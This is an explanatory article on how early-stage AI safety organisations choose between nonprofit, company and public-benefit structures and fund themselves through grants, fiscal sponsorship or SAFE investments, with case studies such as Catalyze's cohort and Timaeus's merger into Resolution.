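# Funding and legal structure of early-stage AI safety organisations

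## Legal forms, grants and seed rounds

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they act in ways their developers did not intend. Large AI companies do some of this work, and small independent organisations do much of the rest. Founders of these small organisations must decide at the start what legal form to take and whose money to accept. The two decisions are linked because a company can sell shares and a charity cannot, but many donors hesitate to give money to a company.

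People in the field disagree about whether a nonprofit, an ordinary company, or a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose serves safety best. The choice is most pressing for early-stage organisations, meaning those that are still being founded or are in their first two or three years and have no secure long-term income.

### What new organisations do and what they cost

Catalyze, an incubator for AI safety groups, ran a London programme for eleven new organisations in the winter of 2024/25. They give a fair idea of the range of early-stage groups. Anchor Research writes evaluations that test how AI agents behave when they run for days or weeks. Luthien builds tools for AI control, which means overseeing a model on the assumption that it may be working against its users. More Light protects insiders who speak up about AI companies, and the AI Leadership Collective trains employees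 of those companies to start safety projects at work.

Funders want many more new AI safety projects. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, lists policy advice in neglected countries and information security among the gaps. Its call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, draws a comparison with aviation, which has incident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors. Ralston, an investor, also asks for better information security in *Accelerating Safely*, along with forecasting tools and early warning of new pathogens.

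Most of the money goes on people and computing. In spring 2025, Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, appealed for donations on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. He had raised about $160,000 in twelve months, including a $150,000 seed grant, and planned to spend new donations on salary, computing and paid access to AI models. He could just afford a second full-time hire, and thought he might be able to afford a third if the appeal raised more than $100,000.

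Most of the other Catalyze organisations wanted between $50,000 and $700,000 for their first months or year. Computing can take the larger share of the money. Lyra Research, which wants AI agents to carry out safety research, sought $100,000 for six months, largely to run models. Walker (2026) reported in *State of Startup Compensation Highlights From 1M Employees* that spending on AI use is also replacing some payroll at ordinary startups.

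The median seed-stage company has four employees, according to Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025*. The evaluation group Apollo Research was unusually large when it launched with eight people in 2023. Hiring is hard because new organisations compete with AI companies for staff. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts annual pay at around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and over $30 million for the most sought-after people at the leading companies. One Catalyze founder sought $400,000 to cover three technical co-founders and other start-up expenses, so the co-founders' pay would be near the bottom of that range. Premises add to the expense. Mox, a community space with a team of five, was spending roughly $1.2 million a year in 2025.

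### The forms open to founders

A US nonprofit may earn revenue, but it has no owners and may not distribute profits. Most that work on AI safety seek recognition under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts them from income tax and lets US donors deduct their gifts. A 501(c)(3) organisation may do only limited lobbying and may not back candidates for office, which matters to policy groups. A project without charitable status can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives grants on its behalf, usually for a percentage fee.

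The standard legal form for a startup is the Delaware C-corporation, a company with shareholders that pays tax on its own profits. Founders incorporate in Delaware wherever they work, because investors know its company law. For example, Netholabs, a brain-emulation group in London, has a Delaware parent company and a UK subsidiary. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is the same kind of company, but its charter also names a public benefit that directors must balance against shareholders' interests.

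In England and Wales, the closest equivalent to a 501(c)(3) is a registered charity, often a charitable incorporated organisation or a charitable company limited by guarantee. A private company limited by shares corresponds to the C-corporation. UK law has no exact equivalent to the PBC. The closest is the community interest company (CIC), which restricts its owners more because it must keep its assets for the benefit of the community and the law caps any dividends.

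| Form | Who controls it | Who may receive profits | What money it can take | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 501(c)(3) nonprofit | A board; nobody owns it | Nobody | Donations, grants, fees, loans | Days to incorporate, then months for tax status |
| Fiscally sponsored project | The sponsor in law, the founders day to day | Nobody | Donations and grants, through the sponsor | Weeks |
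| Delaware C-corporation | A board that shareholders elect | Shareholders | Investment, sales, loans, some grants | Days |
| Delaware PBC | A board that shareholders elect | Shareholders | As for a C-corporation, with more funders open to giving grants | Days |
| UK charity | Trustees | Nobody | Donations, grants, fees, loans | Weeks to months |
| UK CIC | Directors, under a regulator | Shareholders, if any, up to a cap | Grants, sales, loans, limited investment | Weeks |
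| UK company limited by shares | A board that shareholders elect | Shareholders | Investment, sales, loans, some grants | About a day |

Incorporating a company in Delaware usually costs a few hundred dollars before legal advice, and a public benefit corporation (PBC) costs about the same. In the UK, the company registry charges a modest fee, and the Charity Commission registers charities for free. The wait for charitable status is more of a burden in the US.

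In early March 2026, the IRS, the US tax authority, was issuing 80% of its decisions on Form 1023, the full application for tax-exempt status, within 191 days. It had not yet assigned a reviewer to any application that arrived after 8 September 2025. The 191-day figure was the same in January, when Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn’t recognized name change?* attributed such delays to a staff shortage. *Instructions for IRS Form 1023* gives the 2025 fee as $600, and Wegner CPAs' *Form 1023 and Form 1023-EZ FAQs* estimates that the paperwork takes 20 to 50 hours.

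A shorter form, the 1023-EZ, costs $275, and most applicants get a decision within 22 days. However, only organisations that expect to take in no more than $50,000 a year may file it, and almost every group in the Catalyze programme wanted more than that. Founders who file the full form can ask for faster review if they would otherwise lose a grant they need to keep operating. The IRS's *Applying for exemption* suggests that they name the funder, the amount and the date they would lose the grant. The agency may still refuse the request.

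A nonprofit can start work while its application for 501(c)(3) status is pending, and recognition is normally retroactive to its founding date if it applies within 27 months. Funders may still want proof of status sooner. Luthien's application was pending when it approached the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder that asked nonprofits for either 501(c)(3) status or a fiscal sponsor. Dhyani asked Manifund to act as sponsor and agreed to its 5% fee. The fund then told him he could apply with his status pending, but the form still called for an organisation with proof of charitable status, so he entered Manifund's charity and added a note.

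Sponsorship is much quicker. In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, Convergence Analysis promises an answer within two weeks of an introductory call, for projects that will spend at least $100,000 a year. It charges about 7% of spending. Ashgro, another sponsor, typically charges between 5% and 10% of a project's revenue. On a budget of $400,000, 7% comes to $28,000 a year. That is far more than a single $600 filing fee, but the sponsor also takes on payroll, bookkeeping and tax returns. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* points out that an early-stage organisation without charitable status needs a sponsor to receive money from donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which many wealthy people give.

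The larger drawback of fiscal sponsorship is that the project gives up some control. Under Model A, the comprehensive arrangement that Superbloom (2026) offers, the project's staff become the sponsor's employees and the sponsor bears full legal liability. The sponsor also owns any intellectual property the project creates, unless a written agreement says otherwise. Other sponsors leave projects more autonomy, and Northeastern University School of Law (2025) advises projects to compare sponsors on this point before signing. Founders who hope to leave one day have good reason to agree early on who will keep the code and any remaining money. The Safe AI Forum, for example, which runs international dialogues on AI risk, began under the research nonprofit FAR.AI and had become an independent nonprofit by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

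### How a grant works

A grant is money that the recipient does not repay and that gives the funder no ownership. A restricted grant pays for a particular project or budget, and the recipient needs the funder's permission to spend it on anything else. A general grant supports the organisation as a whole, so the founders can change plans without asking. Funders often pay larger grants in instalments, with later payments depending on a report or a milestone. When the term ends, the organisation has to apply again, and funders are not obliged to renew the grant.

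Some funders describe their grants in investors' terms. In Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind, a "pre-seed" grant is $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months, usually to develop an idea and build a team. A "seed" grant is $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months. Recipients can ask for more before the first grant runs out, perhaps after only three months if the work is going well. Individuals can receive pre-seed money before setting up a legal entity, but seed applicants must have an entity or a fiscal sponsor, or be ready to arrange one quickly. Coefficient Giving will consider public benefit corporations with a charitable purpose but does not expect to fund other for-profit companies, and it warns that any for-profit grant takes extra time.

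Many organisations start on far less. EA Funds, a grantmaker, says a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all. Such sums can come from regranting, in which a funder gives individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgement. *Regranting in 2026* describes how ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, received $38,000 from two regrantors when its whole budget was $35,000 a year. The money let its founder cut back on paid consulting, and ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff. People who promote regranting chose this success as an example, so it is better evidence of how regranting can work than of how often it does.

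### How a seed investment works

A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of ownership to outside investors, and a smaller, earlier sale is a pre-seed round. The company can sell shares at once, which is called a priced round, or set the price later. Many startups set it later by using a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), a contract that the startup accelerator Y Combinator created in 2013. Y Combinator's *The SAFE* defines it as money now in exchange for a right to shares later.

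The main term to negotiate is the valuation cap, the highest company valuation at which the investor's money will turn into shares. Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund, for example, invests $100,000 at a $10 million cap, as McKay reported in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. If that cap is post-money, as in Y Combinator's standard form since 2018, the sum is short:

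$100,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1%

"Post-money" means that the $10 million already includes everything the company raises on SAFEs. Other SAFEs therefore reduce the founders' share, not this investor's 1%. The SAFE converts into shares automatically when the company holds a priced round. The new investors' shares then dilute everyone. If they take 20% of the company, and it sets aside another 10% for future staff, the 1% becomes 0.7%.

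The cap rewards investors for coming in early. Suppose an investor holds a $100,000 SAFE with a $10 million cap. If new investors value the company at $40 million before their own money goes in, the SAFE still converts as though the company were worth $10 million, so the holder gets a stake worth about $400,000. If they value it at $5 million, below the cap, the SAFE converts at that lower valuation, and the holder gets roughly 2% before dilution.

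According to Y Combinator's *Safe User Guide*, if another firm buys the company before a priced round, the SAFE holder receives the greater of the original $100,000 and the value of the 1%. If the company closes before a priced round, the holder is due the $100,000 back, but creditors are paid first and there may be nothing left. A SAFE has no maturity date, so the company has no deadline for repayment.

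A SAFE investor holds no shares and has no shareholder's vote until the SAFE converts. Investors often get board seats and vetoes in the priced round, and by then the founders' share may have fallen sharply. In one of Y Combinator's worked examples, a company sells 15% through SAFEs, grants 8% in share options to early staff and then raises a typical first large priced round. Investors and present and future staff end up with 52.62%, leaving the founders with less than half.

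Some SAFEs have a discount instead of a cap, which gives the investor a percentage off the price paid in the next priced round. A most-favoured-nation SAFE has neither, according to Y Combinator's *Download the Safe*, so the investor invests without fixing any price. If the company later issues a SAFE with a lower cap or a bigger discount, the earlier investor can claim those better terms, according to Warp's *Y Combinator SAFE Explained*.

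### What eleven founding teams chose

Catalyze let its participants choose their own structure, and their choices varied. Their self-descriptions date from the end of the programme.

| Organisation | Work | Structure | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Testing safeguards against AI that subverts them | Most likely nonprofit, exploring for-profit | $400,000 |
| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed company | Tools to automate safety research | PBC | $400,000 |
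| TamperSec | Tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware | C-corporation, likely to become a PBC | Up to $1.5 million, plus $500,000 for a transparency project |
| Netholabs | Brain recordings for whole brain emulation | C-corporation | An investment round of unstated size |
| More Light | Protection for insiders at AI companies | Nonprofit | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | AI agents that do safety research | Most likely nonprofit, exploring for-profit | $100,000 |
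| Luthien | AI control tools | Nonprofit | $500,000 |
| Live Theory | New research methods | Nonprofit for now, open to for-profit | $100,000–500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Long-running tests of AI agents | Most likely nonprofit, with a fiscal sponsor | $50,000–200,000 |
| Aintelope | Brain-inspired alignment research | Nonprofit | 475,000, currency unstated |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for AI company staff | Nonprofit | $264,000 for six months |

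Of the eleven teams from one incubator, three were companies and eight were nonprofits or leaning that way, though only four of the eight stated without qualification that they were nonprofits. This sample cannot represent the whole field, but some of the choices make sense given the teams' work. Both groups that build specialised hardware chose to be companies, while More Light and the AI Leadership Collective, which serve individual employees, chose to be nonprofits.

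Organisations doing similar work could still favour different legal forms, however. Lyra Research and Thibodeau's company had nearly the same plan, to use AI agents to speed up safety research, but Lyra leaned towards a nonprofit while Thibodeau's company became a PBC. Thibodeau chose a for-profit so that he could scale quickly. Companies could also seek philanthropic funding. TamperSec already had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Netholabs welcomed sponsorship for particular projects, and Thibodeau was open to both donations and investments.

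## The case for starting as a nonprofit

People often ask Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, whether they can start a for-profit safety organisation. She tells them they can, but should try a nonprofit first. In her view, founders face a trade-off between how much money they can raise and how far that money pulls their work away from safety.

Woods concedes that nonprofit founders spend some effort pleasing funders. But most funders in this field also want AI to go well, so founders who follow a funder's wishes are still working on safety, guided by the funder's judgement of what helps. Customers mostly buy a product to solve their own problems, so a company that follows its customers may drift away from safety altogether, which Woods considers a far larger distortion.

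She accepts that companies can raise much more money, but argues that it only helps an organisation move faster, which is no use if it is heading the wrong way. People in AI safety can easily believe they are helping while they make matters worse, so she puts direction ahead of speed. She makes an exception when research is so expensive that only a handful of funders can pay for it and all of them have said no. A company may then be the only option left, and she says the founders should work hard to stop the business from changing their goal.

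### Feedback from customers

A commenter who had worked with nonprofit boards and funders, and in private companies, replied that nonprofits learn slowly. Grants often run on a yearly cycle and results are hard to measure, so a nonprofit can keep doing work that sounds good to funders but changes nothing. The commenter thought this was the most common outcome for new nonprofits. A business soon finds out whether anyone wants its product. This feedback matters most for auditing and testing, because a good test of whether an AI agent can act on its own achieves nothing if no developer adopts it. The commenter thought it may matter little for policy work.

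Woods answered that a company can tell from its sales whether it has solved the customer's problem, but not whether it has made a catastrophe less likely. An evaluation could sell well without measuring anything relevant to the worst risks. She also guessed that the typical safety nonprofit has no effect and that the typical safety company makes the danger slightly worse, but neither side offered figures.

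The commenter's point is strong for audits and tests, where a paying developer is decent evidence that somebody will use the work. But a nonprofit can also charge fees, so its founders can get the same evidence without selling shares. The point is therefore a stronger argument for having customers than for being a company.

### The economics of a ban on profits

Some work has no customers. Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying, so few have a reason to buy it. Carol N and Austin (2026) describe basic research as a textbook example in *Don't default to nonprofit*, an article for Manifund. They mostly argue for companies, which they expect to grow larger and learn faster, but they think nonprofits are the clearer fit for published research, public advocacy, watchdogs that monitor AI companies, and work for people who cannot pay.

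In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed that donors would rather give to a nonprofit than to a company because of what he called contract failure. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) illustrates this with hospitals. A patient in an emergency cannot compare hospitals or bargain over treatment. If the people who run the hospital may not take its profits, they gain less by cheating the patient, so the patient has more reason to trust them.

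Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this idea into a model in which even a selfish founder may choose to be a nonprofit. The founder picks a legal form, sells a product at price P, and only then decides on its quality, q. Customers cannot enforce quality in court. Quality costs c(q) to produce. The founder also loses b, in reputation or conscience, for every unit by which quality falls short of the ideal, q*. A company's owner keeps the surplus in cash and ends up with:

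P − c(q) − b(q* − q)

A nonprofit's founder can enjoy the surplus only through perks, such as a better office or shorter hours. Each dollar of perks is worth d to the founder, where d is less than 1:

d × [P − c(q)] − b(q* − q)

Cutting corners saves a nonprofit as much money as it saves a company, but the nonprofit's founder enjoys the savings less and so cuts fewer corners. Suppose that quality q costs c(q) = q²/2, that both people value each unit of quality at b = 1, and that a dollar saved is worth d = 0.5 to the nonprofit's founder, compared with 1 to the company's owner. The company's owner then chooses a quality of 1, and the nonprofit's founder chooses 2.

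Customers foresee this and pay the nonprofit more. If the ideal quality is 2 and customers would pay $10 for it, the nonprofit charges $10, spends $2 on production and turns the other $8 into perks worth $4 to its founder. The company delivers one unit less of quality, so it has to lower its price by m, the value customers place on that unit. It spends $0.50 on production and its owner loses $1 in reputation, which leaves the owner with $8.50 − m. The founder therefore does better with a nonprofit if m is more than $4.50. If customers would pay $20 for the ideal product, m has to be more than $9.50. Nonprofit status therefore suits work that earns little surplus and whose hidden quality matters a lot to the people paying for it.

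Donors have less protection than customers because they usually cannot take their money back or switch to another provider. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, an unrestricted gift to a company makes its owner richer without changing quality. A gift to a nonprofit raises quality, because a founder who already has plenty of perks gains little from saving another dollar. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that needing donations is probably the most important reason to choose nonprofit status.

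### How well the theory fits AI safety

The public-good argument fits published safety research well, because any AI developer can read a new proof or use a free software tool without having helped to fund it. It is a poor fit for monitoring products and private audits, which the seller can withhold from anyone who does not pay.

Donors to AI safety struggle to judge quality. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson praised an early grant to a mathematical research programme but admitted that he was not well placed to say whether it would succeed, and he relied partly on specialists' endorsements. A ban on profits protects donors from a founder who would pocket the money or cut corners to save it. But it does not protect them from an honest founder with a bad research idea, which is at least as great a worry in this field.

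*Agents Without Principals* points out that the ban on distributing profits doesn't help a donor choose between two nonprofits, since both are subject to it. The article also warns that an organisation without shareholders may become wasteful, and that the waste may cost more than the profits a company would have paid out.

The theory is also weaker for organisations that charge fees. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (Ellman, 1982) argued that contract failure explains why donors prefer nonprofits but confuses the analysis when applied to customers. Hansmann (1981) had already stressed that contract failure is much milder for the services that fee-charging nonprofits usually sell. *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009) extended Glaeser and Shleifer's model to repeated sales and found that founders prefer a for-profit when they can sustain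 a reputation for quality.

AI developers pay for audits of their models, but the public bears much of the risk if an audit is poor. An auditor that tests models for the same few developers every year could gain business from a reputation for being easy on clients. The diamond trade is a similar case. The sellers are ordinary companies, but the Gemological Institute of America, which certifies the stones, is a nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer presume that this is partly to reassure buyers that the sellers cannot easily corrupt it. By the same reasoning, an AI auditor might do well to be a nonprofit even though it has paying customers.

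Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether nonprofits deserve more trust. Glaeser and Shleifer cite a finding that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way of keeping patients calm. They also note some comparisons of hospitals that found little difference in quality, perhaps because researchers, like patients, find hidden quality hard to measure. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and rejects the usual method, which compares what nonprofit and for-profit managers would personally gain from cheating.

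Hwang and Lund add that nonprofits own successful breweries and furniture makers, whose customers can easily judge the product. They suggest that a clear purpose guides managers and motivates staff, and so partly fills the role of shareholders. Nonprofits need this substitute because outside supervision is weak. State attorneys general lack the resources for it, and donors may not pay enough attention. However, Hwang and Lund's theory concerns nonprofits funded mainly by business income, so it applies only loosely to a safety group funded by grants.

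A committed founder could bring the same purpose to a company, but a nonprofit's legal ban on taking profits makes that commitment easier to believe when the founder has little reputation. Glaeser and Shleifer remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have convinced everyone of her commitment to good care even if she had run a for-profit, but few first-time founders have a reputation like hers.

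### Whether abundant grants weaken the case for companies

Woods's main concession is that companies can raise more money. Ben Stewart argued in July 2026, in the comments under Carol N and Austin's article, that growth in philanthropy may shrink that advantage. Stewart, who works at the grantmaker Longview but was writing in a personal capacity, expects grantmakers to become faster and more willing to fund rapid growth. He thinks the near future may be the easiest time in history to found an ambitious nonprofit.

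Stewart agreed that founders should consider starting a company, but he thought few should choose to. A small number of organisations earn most of the world's profits, and a small number probably do much of the good. Reaching the top on either measure usually takes obsessive effort, and the choices that maximise profit are rarely the ones that do the most good. He therefore expected most successful organisations to do well on one measure and only moderately on the other. He had no particular wish to see profitable companies that do little good, and he thought an organisation that does a lot of good but earns little might as well have been a nonprofit.

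Austin doubted that raising donations would become much less painful. Funders of his projects, including Mox, had each asked why another funder was not paying, and sorting this out was taking weeks to months. Stewart replied that funders have less reason to wait for others to pay when they have more money than good projects. He also disputed that a shortage of grantmakers prevents philanthropy from growing. By his rough figures, some of which came from an AI model, venture capital firms invest $4–8 million a year per employee, and Coefficient Giving grants about $5.9 million. If the figures are right, venture capital is bigger mainly because it employs far more people.

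Carol suspected that grantmakers hold back more because they fear funding harmful or low-quality projects than because they lack money. If so, larger budgets will not make them quicker to fund projects. Stewart found the worry reasonable and agreed that money alone would not solve every problem. The concern applies most to new founders, because they have the least evidence to show a cautious grantmaker.

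### How Timaeus grew

Timaeus began with an untested idea. In 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues sought funding for six months of work on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. They wrote in their Manifund proposal that they had secured no other money, though they had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to Lightspeed.

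Four of Manifund's regrantors gave Hoogland's team $143,200, starting that August. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland. Hoogland told Richardson that the money let the team start months earlier and that, because the grant was public, other funders could see who was backing the research.

*Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) launched the organisation that October. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 later in the autumn. After four months, Timaeus had produced several papers and a free software package, and had given talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its position was still precarious. In 2024 it had enough money to last about six months, and Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* asked donors to extend that to about a year.

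Manifund (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, later gave Timaeus larger grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. The funder lists two grants to Timaeus totalling $1,557,000, so Manifund's smaller figure may combine them.

In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit first called Sequent. The leaders of Timaeus founded Resolution with researchers from the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Resolution aims to find stronger grounds for confidence in a powerful AI system before anyone builds it, and plans to use AI to automate much of the research. Its founders hoped to raise $100–150 million at the start, largely because running AI models at the scale this requires is expensive. They expected one large organisation to attract this money more easily than several small ones, and to spread the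 cost of good security over more research.

Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million. Of this, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation.

Resolution is a serious counterexample to the view that nonprofits have to stay small. *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* calls it extremely difficult to run a nonprofit on more than $30 million a year. Resolution will exceed that annual level if it spends its base grant within about three and a half years. It has not yet operated at that size, but it aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It pays well above the nonprofit norm but cannot match the equity that leading AI companies offer.

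Timaeus reached this scale only when it joined forces with a government team under Geoffrey Irving, a well-known researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Its previous grants had come to a few million dollars at most. Resolution depends for now on a single funder, Coefficient Giving, so in its case Woods's claim that donors distort incentives only slightly depends on that funder's judgement. The founders value their freedom from AI companies. If they find only evidence that alignment is hard, they write, "We might need to yell", which is easier to do from outside those companies.

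### Manifund's 53-fold return

Manifund calculated what the first donors to Timaeus would have earned if it had been a startup. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant and divided that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

$160 million × 20% ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of Manifund's whole regranting programme up to then.

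The 20% is a judgement, and it is lower than a split by headcount would give. Four of the seven founders named in Resolution's launch announcement came from Timaeus, so that split would credit Timaeus with 57% of the grant and give its donors a 152-fold return. Manifund chose a lower share because Irving may deserve much of the credit. The grant also pays for computing and for researchers Resolution has yet to hire, and nobody can say objectively how much of that money Timaeus attracted.

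Two other choices raise the result. Manifund counts all $160 million, although Resolution may never receive the conditional $52 million. It also leaves out dilution. To infer Timaeus's growth in value from the sums raised, it assumes that donors would have bought the same share of the organisation every year, but each new round would have reduced the earlier donors' stakes. If donors bought 20% each year, the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have cut the first donors' stake to about 51% of its original size (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

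| Assumption | Amount credited to Timaeus | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's: 20% of the full grant | $32 million | 53-fold |
| Credit by number of founders | $91 million | 152-fold |
| 20% of the base grant only | $21.6 million | 36-fold |
| 20% of the full grant, with dilution | $32 million | 27-fold |
| 20% of the base grant, with dilution | $21.6 million | 18-fold |

In the last three rows, the returns from the first regrants would no longer cover the whole regranting budget, though the 36-fold return would almost cover it.

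The comparison with a startup is loose. An investor who backs a company at a high valuation expects future profits. Coefficient Giving is paying for research that may fail, so the size of its grant reflects what the work costs and what the funder hopes it will achieve, rather than results. Manifund also picked Timaeus with hindsight, as possibly the best AI safety grant of 2023 on this measure, so Timaeus is a poor guide to how nonprofits usually fare.

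The whole return would not have been due to the first donors, either. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thinks Timaeus would probably have got its later funding without the regrants, but Hoogland is "pretty sure" that they played a significant role in securing it. Both agree that the regrants let Timaeus start several months earlier.

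## The case for starting as a company

Early investors in a successful company usually get money back that they can spend on the next project, but the regrantors who funded Timaeus early did not. This is one of several reasons why Carol N and Austin think founders should not choose a nonprofit out of habit.

Carol N and Austin regard a company as another legal vehicle for doing good. When somebody buys a useful product, the buyer and the company share the gain. But a company cannot earn money from public goods or from people who cannot pay. They therefore suggest that founders ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. If some can, founders should consider charging them, and rely on donations only when nobody can.

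*AI Safety Needs Startups* (2026), by Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, makes a similar argument. It was published by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and compares AI with card payments. A bank releases the money in every card fraud, but payment processors and card networks can stop fraud too. A request to an AI model likewise passes through several companies' software, and a safety company could add a check at each step. Governments could then require safeguards that companies can already buy.

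An earlier essay, *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, came from AE Studio, a consulting firm that planned to launch such startups itself. Mawby is also building an AI safety company, so both essays come from people with a stake in the answer.

### Growth from shares and revenue

A company can raise money by selling shares, even before it has any revenue, instead of repeatedly applying for grants. It can then build something people will buy and spend the income on further growth, which makes the next round of shares easier to sell. Carol N and Austin cite Apollo Research and Elicit, which makes AI research tools, as nonprofits that spun off companies to scale up. They also think Google would have achieved far less as a nonprofit, even though it started without a business model.

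Google, like Timaeus, is an example chosen with hindsight. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* accepts that most startups will fail and bases its case on the few that succeed. One commenter replied that investors can spread this risk over many companies, while a founder has only one. As a remedy, the essay proposes a "windfall trust", in which founders hold small stakes in each other's companies, so that one great success would pay them all. This would protect founders financially, but they could still spend years on work that failed.

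Raising money from investors has another advantage that does not depend on the company becoming large. *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* argues that donors who care about safety already spend their money fairly well, while investors spend theirs badly from an altruistic point of view. A $1 million grant may therefore take $1 million from another safety project, whereas an investment mostly takes money from ordinary startups. The argument is weaker if donors have more money than good projects to fund, as Stewart expects, because a grant then takes very little from other projects.

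Growth can also do harm if a safety startup makes AI more capable or increases demand for it. The AE Studio essay treats this contribution as negligible compared with the rest of the industry's. One co-author guessed, without giving data, that voluntary restraint slows progress in AI capabilities by 5% at most, while probably halving progress in safety. The essay also cites a survey in which about 70% of grant-funded alignment researchers disagreed that people should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities. The survey did not measure how much such work speeds up AI.

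A company may also keep its findings secret. Mawby and Landes reply that secret research is better than none, as long as startups bring new people into the field instead of hiring them from nonprofits. They add that companies sometimes give discoveries away, as Volvo did with its patent on the three-point seat belt. But a startup whose only asset is its method has more to lose by doing this than Volvo, which still had cars to sell. A commenter on the AE Studio essay, who had worked at several startups, thought the most likely payoff for an alignment startup was a sale to a large AI company, and noted that this would discourage it from publishing everything.

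### Sales as evidence of usefulness

Customers can judge a company's work within days or even seconds. Carol N and Austin estimate that donors usually judge an organisation's work every 3 to 12 months, and donors often have to guess what future people would want. Mawby and Landes add that a company's failure is easy to see because it runs out of money.

Most of Manifund's income comes from its 5% fee, so it earns less if people stop finding its website useful. Carol N and Austin prefer this to persuading a busy grantmaker of its value. But Manifund is a nonprofit, so it gets this feedback without selling shares.

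Carol N and Austin say that making money does not prove a company is doing good. A company can profit by harming third parties, selling addictive products, influencing regulation in its favour or shutting out competitors. They call revenue a useful proxy for the real goal. As Woods objected, revenue is a weak guide to whether a catastrophe has become less likely, partly because most of the people at risk are not customers.

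The AE Studio essay advises founders to pick a smaller problem and let customers judge their solution if they cannot tell whether they are making progress on the whole alignment problem. It concedes in a footnote that customers' judgments reflect "your society's perception of reality" instead of reality itself. Customers may also reward a method that works on today's models but will fail on more capable ones. The essay responds that developers can probably detect the failure as models improve and use it as evidence, although a sudden jump in AI ability would make this harder.

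Mawby and Landes go further and defend some mission drift. They argue that pressure to earn revenue is useful when a founder's first idea was bad, because it forces a change of plan. But poor sales look the same whether an idea is useless or mainly protects people who are not buying it. Founders need other evidence to tell the two apart, and a company running out of money has little time to collect it.

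### Reliance on a few grantmakers

A small group of trusted grantmakers has long decided which AI safety projects get money. Carol N and Austin doubt that the number of grantmakers can keep up if funding grows a hundredfold. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oli explains that trust is scarce because a rich person giving away a fortune needs somebody to manage it, and a dishonest manager who took just 5% could cost them many millions. Rich donors therefore tend to choose people they already know well.

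Companies can approach a much larger pool of funders. Mawby and Landes put venture capital for AI at about $190 billion in 2025. They note that Flapping Airplanes, an AI lab, raised $180 million in one round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. They write that a company with a strong business case can turn to many other investors if one loses interest.

That condition matters because the $190 billion is for AI in general, and most of these investors have no special interest in safety. Carol N and Austin accept that a company without revenue still depends on trust, but from investors instead of grantmakers. They think the better choice depends on the project.

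Philanthropic grants have also grown. Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is nearly as large as the Flapping Airplanes round. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks were made in the same calendar year as Resolution's. Larger grants let a funder give away more without hiring staff in proportion, which partly answers the worry about numbers, but they do not reduce reliance on that funder. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says it hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources, but only after its methods have shown success.

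### Pay in shares

A company can give early staff shares that may become very valuable, and it can pay market salaries with less scrutiny than a nonprofit. Mawby and Landes expect this to attract strong engineers. Austin thinks shares also help record who deserves credit for a success. In the nonprofit world people settle this through reputation, which he doubts will work in a much larger field. He asked whether the founder of a charity that spends $100 million a year could ever draw a salary to match.

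Stewart answered that charities can pay more as they grow, and that the chief executive of the Gates Foundation earns $1.7 million a year. He agreed that companies reward extreme success far better, and thought nonprofit funders should try to fix this. But he doubted that shares are a good record of who deserves credit, because company boards judge executives mainly on profit, and some senior engineers probably contribute more than chief executives who earn many times as much.

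For early employees, shares are a gamble that most will lose if most startups fail. The leading AI companies also offer shares, so a safety startup that offers them can close only part of the pay gap. Shares also give staff a personal reason to prefer whatever raises the company's value. Stewart was slightly worried that people who join without strong altruistic motives might make the wrong decision when money and safety conflict. The AE Studio essay treats "mercenaries" as less of a concern, as long as the employer can check that they deliver what they promised. Checking is easier with a software tool than with research whose value may take years to become clear.

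### Founders who later fund others

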